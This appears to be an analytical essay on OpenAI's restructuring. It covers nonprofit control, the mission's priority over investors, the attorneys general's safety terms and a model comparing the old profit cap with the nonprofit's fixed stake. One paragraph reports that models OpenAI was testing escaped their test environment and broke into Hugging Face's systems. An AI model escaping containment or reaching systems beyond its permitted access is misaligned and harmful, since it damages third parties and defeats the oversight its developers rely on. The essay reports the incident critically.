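OpenAI's defenders can also argue that the mission was never at risk, because the new company would have shared it. Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025 that OpenAI had "never planned to have the nonprofit convert into anything" and had always planned a PBC "with the same mission" (Office of Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, *Senator Blunt Rochester Questions OpenAI CEO Sam Altman During Commerce Hearing*, 2025).

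He was right about the mission, and some of his critics were wrong. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (November 2025) said that OpenAI had not committed to making the mission the PBC's public benefit. But OpenAI had named "the OpenAI mission as its public benefit interest" in the December 2024 post, though this was a published intention and not yet a term in a corporate certificate.

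Altman's answer doesn't settle the dispute, though, because a company can keep the same mission but give it a different priority. The critics mainly objected that the PBC's directors would weigh the mission against shareholders' returns, and naming the mission as the public benefit only makes it one of the things they must weigh.

OpenAI's other defence is that in 2019 it reserved the right to "update our implementation". In the same sentence, it hoped that "what we describe below" would last until the mission was complete. Those arrangements included control by the nonprofit's board, the signed agreements and the voting rules. Read literally, the sentence allowed OpenAI to replace any of them, even nonprofit control, with something that served the same purpose.

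The reservation allows a change of legal form, and perhaps a change in who holds control, but it doesn't allow OpenAI to go from putting the mission ahead of investors' returns to balancing the two. Straight after the reservation, OpenAI wrote that it was committed to the mission "legally and personally" however the world evolved. A defender could reply that this commits OpenAI to the mission but not to any particular ranking, and that giving investors more weight had become the best way to pursue the mission. That is hard to reconcile with agreements under which the Charter "always comes first". A sentence on a website also could not have amended the contracts that investors had signed.

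A PBC could also have still ranked the mission above investors. Delaware law lets a company put rules for its directors in its certificate of incorporation, and in May 2025 Not for Private Gain asked the attorneys general to require a rule that put the mission above every other interest.

OpenAI's December 2024 explanation suggests that it wanted to change the ranking of the mission above investors. It complained that the board could not directly consider financiers' interests, a restriction it had presented as a strength in 2019. As Not for Private Gain replied, the board could already consider investors' interests when doing so served the mission. It was barred only from favouring them at the mission's expense.

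### What OpenAI restored in 2025

OpenAI's May 2025 announcement restored nonprofit control but not the mission's priority over investors' interests. OpenAI described the future PBC as a company that "has to consider the interests of both shareholders and the mission". The critics pointed out that directors chosen by the nonprofit would have the same duty to balance these interests as directors chosen by investors. If the nonprofit dismissed directors for favouring profit, their replacements might feel bound to make the same choice.

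The two attorneys general obtained further commitments in October. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had made it a priority to keep shareholders' financial interests from diluting the safety mission, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security issues. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board.

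The dangerous but profitable model would now go to that committee, which would not be allowed to consider the revenue. The attorneys general could act if its members let commercial reasons influence them. The October terms nearly restore the 2019 rule on this question.

On questions other than safety and security, the directors still balance the mission against investors' interests. Not for Private Gain gave lobbying as an example, and pricing, which Brundage had raised, would normally be another. OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell exactly which decisions must put the mission first.

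The nonprofit also has less control than it did. It appoints the PBC's directors but no longer manages the business, and the other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months with two-thirds of the votes. The two boards have almost the same members. After Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board on 9 September 2026, two of its 11 members were not on the PBC's board, according to OpenAI Report Card, a critical review of the agreement's first year.

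The nonprofit's power to appoint directors comes from a special class of stock, Class N, not from its ordinary shares. It could sell its whole financial stake and keep control, as Bracy (2026) noted in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. It could also give up the Class N stock. The memorandum leaves that decision to the nonprofit's board, which must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to any change that would end the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors.

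OpenAI kept the Charter, but with less legal force. The memorandum requires the PBC to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. The PBC's certificate does not include the promise to stop competing and assist, and the critics think the promise would bind the company only if it did. In April 2026 OpenAI issued new principles that omit the promise, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website that September.

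There is some evidence of how the safety terms work in practice. Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and met no resistance. Two months later OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required".

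Not for Private Gain (2026) cited the incident when it rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety issues. The incident is weak evidence of a breach, because the rule applies to directors' decisions, and staff can misjudge a danger without considering profit. The review has a stronger complaint that OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs. The committee's members are all part-time directors, and the review found no public sign that the committee had its own staff.

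## The profit cap and who receives the surplus

The attorneys general restored part of the mission's priority in October 2025, but the profit cap is gone. The nonprofit now gets a fraction of the company's value, whatever that value is, instead of everything above investors' and employees' capped returns. Whether the public lost by the change depends mainly on how profitable OpenAI becomes.

### How the cap worked

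In March 2018 Altman proposed selling equity with a "fixed maximum return", according to Musk's *Second Amended Complaint Musk v. Altman* (2025). A year later, OpenAI limited its first-round investors to 100 times their investment. Someone who put in $10 million would reach the limit only after receiving $1 billion, as TechCrunch explained at the time.

Suppose such a stake would have paid $3 billion without a cap. Under the 2019 terms, the investor keeps $1 billion and the nonprofit receives the other $2 billion. With ordinary shares, the investor keeps all $3 billion, and the nonprofit receives only what its own shares earn.

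The profit caps were contract terms that OpenAI negotiated in advance with each investor, so the company as a whole never had a single cap, and the public knew only the first-round figure. Microsoft was not part of that round, and OpenAI would not disclose Microsoft's cap to Fortune (Kahn, 2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*). The forecast of lower multiples in later rounds did not entitle anyone to a lower cap.

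OpenAI expected the surplus to be much larger than the investors' share. In its 2019 post, it predicted "orders of magnitude more value than we'd owe" to investors and employees. It also told Kahn that AGI would certainly be worth many times the cap, so most of the value would go to humanity.

### How the limits changed

The forecast of lower multiples seems to have been right for several years. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* quotes Altman saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently for new investors. Microsoft's 2019 limit of $20 billion was 20 times its investment.

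By early 2023 Microsoft had invested about $13 billion and was aiming for a return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Wccftech's *OpenAI Is Not So Open* describes the same figure as a ceiling. Under those terms, Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its investment, then 49% until its returns reached $92 billion, after which its stake would go to the nonprofit. If the $92 billion includes the $20 billion from 2019, Microsoft could earn at most $72 billion on the remaining $12 billion, or six times its money.

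Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, puts Microsoft's limit much higher, at 100 times its initial investment (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). That is hard to reconcile with the other evidence, because it would have allowed Microsoft $100 billion on the 2019 investment alone.

In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged the change when *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* described it. Ten such rises would take a cap of 100 times the investment to about 619 times. The $10 million investor could then earn about $6.2 billion instead of $1 billion. After seven rises the limit would pass $3 billion, and the nonprofit would receive nothing from the stake in the example above.

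A growing stake can eventually reach a fixed limit, but it will never reach one that rises 20% a year if it starts below that limit and grows more slowly. The investor would need exceptional returns for a long time before the nonprofit received anything. If the change covered people who had already accepted a fixed limit, the nonprofit gave up part of its surplus without OpenAI publicly explaining why.

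Most of the evidence contradicts Musk's claim that the 2023 Microsoft deal removed the cap. His own complaint described OpenAI Global, LLC, the subsidiary that Microsoft partly owned, as a "capped" entity. In closing arguments, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said Musk had accepted the 2019 and 2021 deals because they capped Microsoft's return. Local News Matters reported that Molo distinguished the 2023 deal by its size and the rights it gave Microsoft to OpenAI's technology. The caps on Microsoft's returns ended under the 2025 restructuring, according to JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*.

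Musk would have a better argument if he said the deal made the cap too weak to matter. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), his lawyers told the jury that Microsoft's long-term stake under the 2023 deal grew by 20% a year. They were probably describing the cap, which rises at the same rate. At that rate, a $92 billion limit would reach about $570 billion after ten increases.

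Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reported Musk's testimony that his view of a capped for-profit "depends on how high the cap is", and that with a "super high" one OpenAI was "really a for-profit at that point". This test is sensible, but Musk had not applied it very carefully. According to The Verge's *We're still talking about whether Musk read the term sheet*, he admitted that he had not closely reviewed the original proposal and seemed unclear about Microsoft's cap.

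### What the nonprofit received instead

OpenAI did not say in December 2024 how many shares the nonprofit would get. The Financial Times reported the next month that the stake under discussion was worth about $30 billion. Not for Private Gain calculated that this was about 19% of OpenAI at its October 2024 valuation, but only 9% at the $340 billion valuation OpenAI was then seeking. Under the old structure the nonprofit reportedly held about 2% of the equity, so nearly all of its financial interest lay in the surplus.

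The nonprofit did considerably better in October 2025. Besides its 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, it received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if OpenAI's shares rise at least tenfold in value within 15 years (about 17% a year). OpenAI called the extra shares "significant additional equity" but did not disclose how many there would be.

The warrant gives the nonprofit back some of what it would have gained from the cap if OpenAI became enormously valuable. Without knowing the number of shares, outsiders cannot tell whether that part is large or token. *Not for Private Gain* also raised the concern that the 15-year deadline gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed, even though its safety committee may need to hold a model back.

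The nonprofit's 26% stake is not guaranteed either, because it shrinks if OpenAI issues new shares to other investors. By May 2026 OpenAI's side was valuing the stake at roughly $200 billion, when the company was worth around $852 billion, according to Law360. That is about 23%, although rounding in the $200 billion figure could explain some of the difference.

### A simple model of the two positions

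A simplified model shows when each arrangement favours the nonprofit. Let V be the total value that OpenAI's owners eventually receive, and C the most that investors and employees together could receive under their caps. Under the cap, the nonprofit gets V − C, or nothing if V is smaller than C. With a fixed share s, it gets sV.

A fixed share s gives the nonprofit more than the cap does when sV is greater than V − C, which means when V is less than C/(1 − s). The break-even value of V is 1.10C for a 9% share, 1.23C for 19%, and 1.35C for 26%. Above that value, the cap gives the nonprofit more.

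| Total value V | Under the cap | With a 9% share | With a 19% share | With a 26% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 0.09C | 0.19C | 0.26C |
| 2C | C | 0.18C | 0.38C | 0.52C |
| 10C | 9C | 0.9C | 1.9C | 2.6C |
| 100C | 99C | 9C | 19C | 26C |

So the nonprofit receives more from the shares if OpenAI is only moderately successful, and more under the cap if it is very successful. Even a small chance of great success can make the cap worth more on average. For example, if V will be either C or 20C, the cap is worth more on average than a 26% share when the chance of 20C is above about 2%. A charity that needs a dependable income might still prefer the shares, because it would probably receive nothing under the cap.

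OpenAI has not disclosed C, but the known figures give a rough minimum. The first round raised over $100 million, so its investors could earn over $10 billion. Adding Microsoft's $92 billion brings the total to at least $102 billion, before counting employees and other investors. The nonprofit's 26% stake implies that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion in October 2025. If V were $500 billion, the nonprofit would do better with 26% only if C were more than $370 billion. The undisclosed limits for employees and other investors could be large enough to bring C above that level.

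The model leaves out the nonprofit's earlier 2% and the later warrant. It also ignores an advantage of the shares, which is that the nonprofit could sell some of them long before any investor reached their profit cap. It assumes V is the same under both arrangements, but OpenAI argued that it could not raise enough money to succeed while the cap remained.

### Did OpenAI need to remove the cap?

OpenAI's argument begins with the cost of building AGI. In 2019 it estimated that it would have to raise "on the order of $10B". In December 2024 it pointed to the hundreds of billions of dollars that major companies were investing in AI, and said that investors needed ordinary shares at that scale.

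The terms of OpenAI's funding support this. According to Ebrahim, the $6.6 billion from its late 2024 round would become debt if OpenAI did not convert to uncapped shares. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, later agreed to invest $40 billion, half of which depended on OpenAI restructuring and lifting the cap, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring*. Two months after the restructuring, SoftBank completed an investment of $41 billion. By February 2026 OpenAI was discussing another $30 billion with SoftBank and up to $60 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft.

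These investors clearly wanted the cap gone, but they might have accepted a generous one. Microsoft had invested $13 billion under caps, more than the total OpenAI estimated in 2019 that it would need to raise. OpenAI had agreed to the condition on the $6.6 billion before it published its plan, so by December it was partly defending a deal it had already made.

The need for new money is also a weaker reason to lift the caps on existing investors' profits. OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors and kept the caps on existing stakes, though this would have left some of the complexity that investors disliked. If it wanted a single kind of stock, a fair exchange would have given holders of capped stakes fewer shares than holders of similar uncapped stakes, with more shares going to the nonprofit.

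The advisers' valuation of the surplus is then decisive. The surplus is hard to value because most of its worth comes from unlikely but enormous outcomes. The advisers' independence is a safeguard, but outsiders cannot check the valuation without the old caps and the terms of the warrant.

Altman wrote in his May 2025 letter that the capped structure had also stopped making sense because many companies were now developing AGI, whereas it had once seemed that one might dominate. Competition probably makes extreme profits less likely, which would lower the value of the surplus. But it would also make the cap less of a burden on investors, so it doesn't explain why they were so keen to remove it.

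At the valuation used in the October 2025 restructuring, Microsoft's 27% stake was worth about $135 billion, well above its $92 billion profit cap and still above the cap after one 20% increase. The comparison is rough, since a share price reflects profits that may arrive over many years or not at all. Even so, it suggests that the cap could have cost Microsoft a lot of money even if OpenAI never dominated the industry.

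OpenAI's other argument was that shares would make the nonprofit sustainable. It is fair to infer that the charity would also get money sooner, though OpenAI did not say so outright in its December post. In 2019 OpenAI had hoped to work out how to make a return only after creating safe AGI, which could have left the nonprofit waiting for decades. The nonprofit's tax return for 2022 showed revenue of $44,485, according to Musk's complaint. In October 2025 the nonprofit's stake was worth about 950 times the cash that donors had given.

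The nonprofit has since committed $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society from AI's risks. It did not announce a timetable for spending the money, and it was slow to build an organisation that could spend it. According to JBizNews, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026. The shares allow the nonprofit to do charitable work earlier, but their value alone doesn't show that it is doing that work.

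Not for Private Gain replied that the cap existed so that outsized profits from AGI would benefit humanity. It said it would welcome a new stake and warrant worth about as much as the nonprofit's old rights, judged by the financial projections OpenAI had shown investors. It said this was unlikely and that the change would otherwise be "a loss for the public". This test is fair because it holds OpenAI to its own expectations and would count the surplus at its likely value, without treating enormous profits as certain.

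OpenAI's best defence is that a large share of AGI's profits is worth nothing to a charity whose company cannot afford to build AGI, and the investors' conditions lend this some support. But switching to ordinary shares would have to improve OpenAI's chances a great deal to make up for what the nonprofit gave up. If V reached 100C, as OpenAI's talk of "orders of magnitude" implied, the nonprofit would get 99C under the cap and 26C from its shares. Leaving aside the warrant and less profitable outcomes, OpenAI would have to be almost four times as likely to reach 100C without the cap for the nonprofit to break even.
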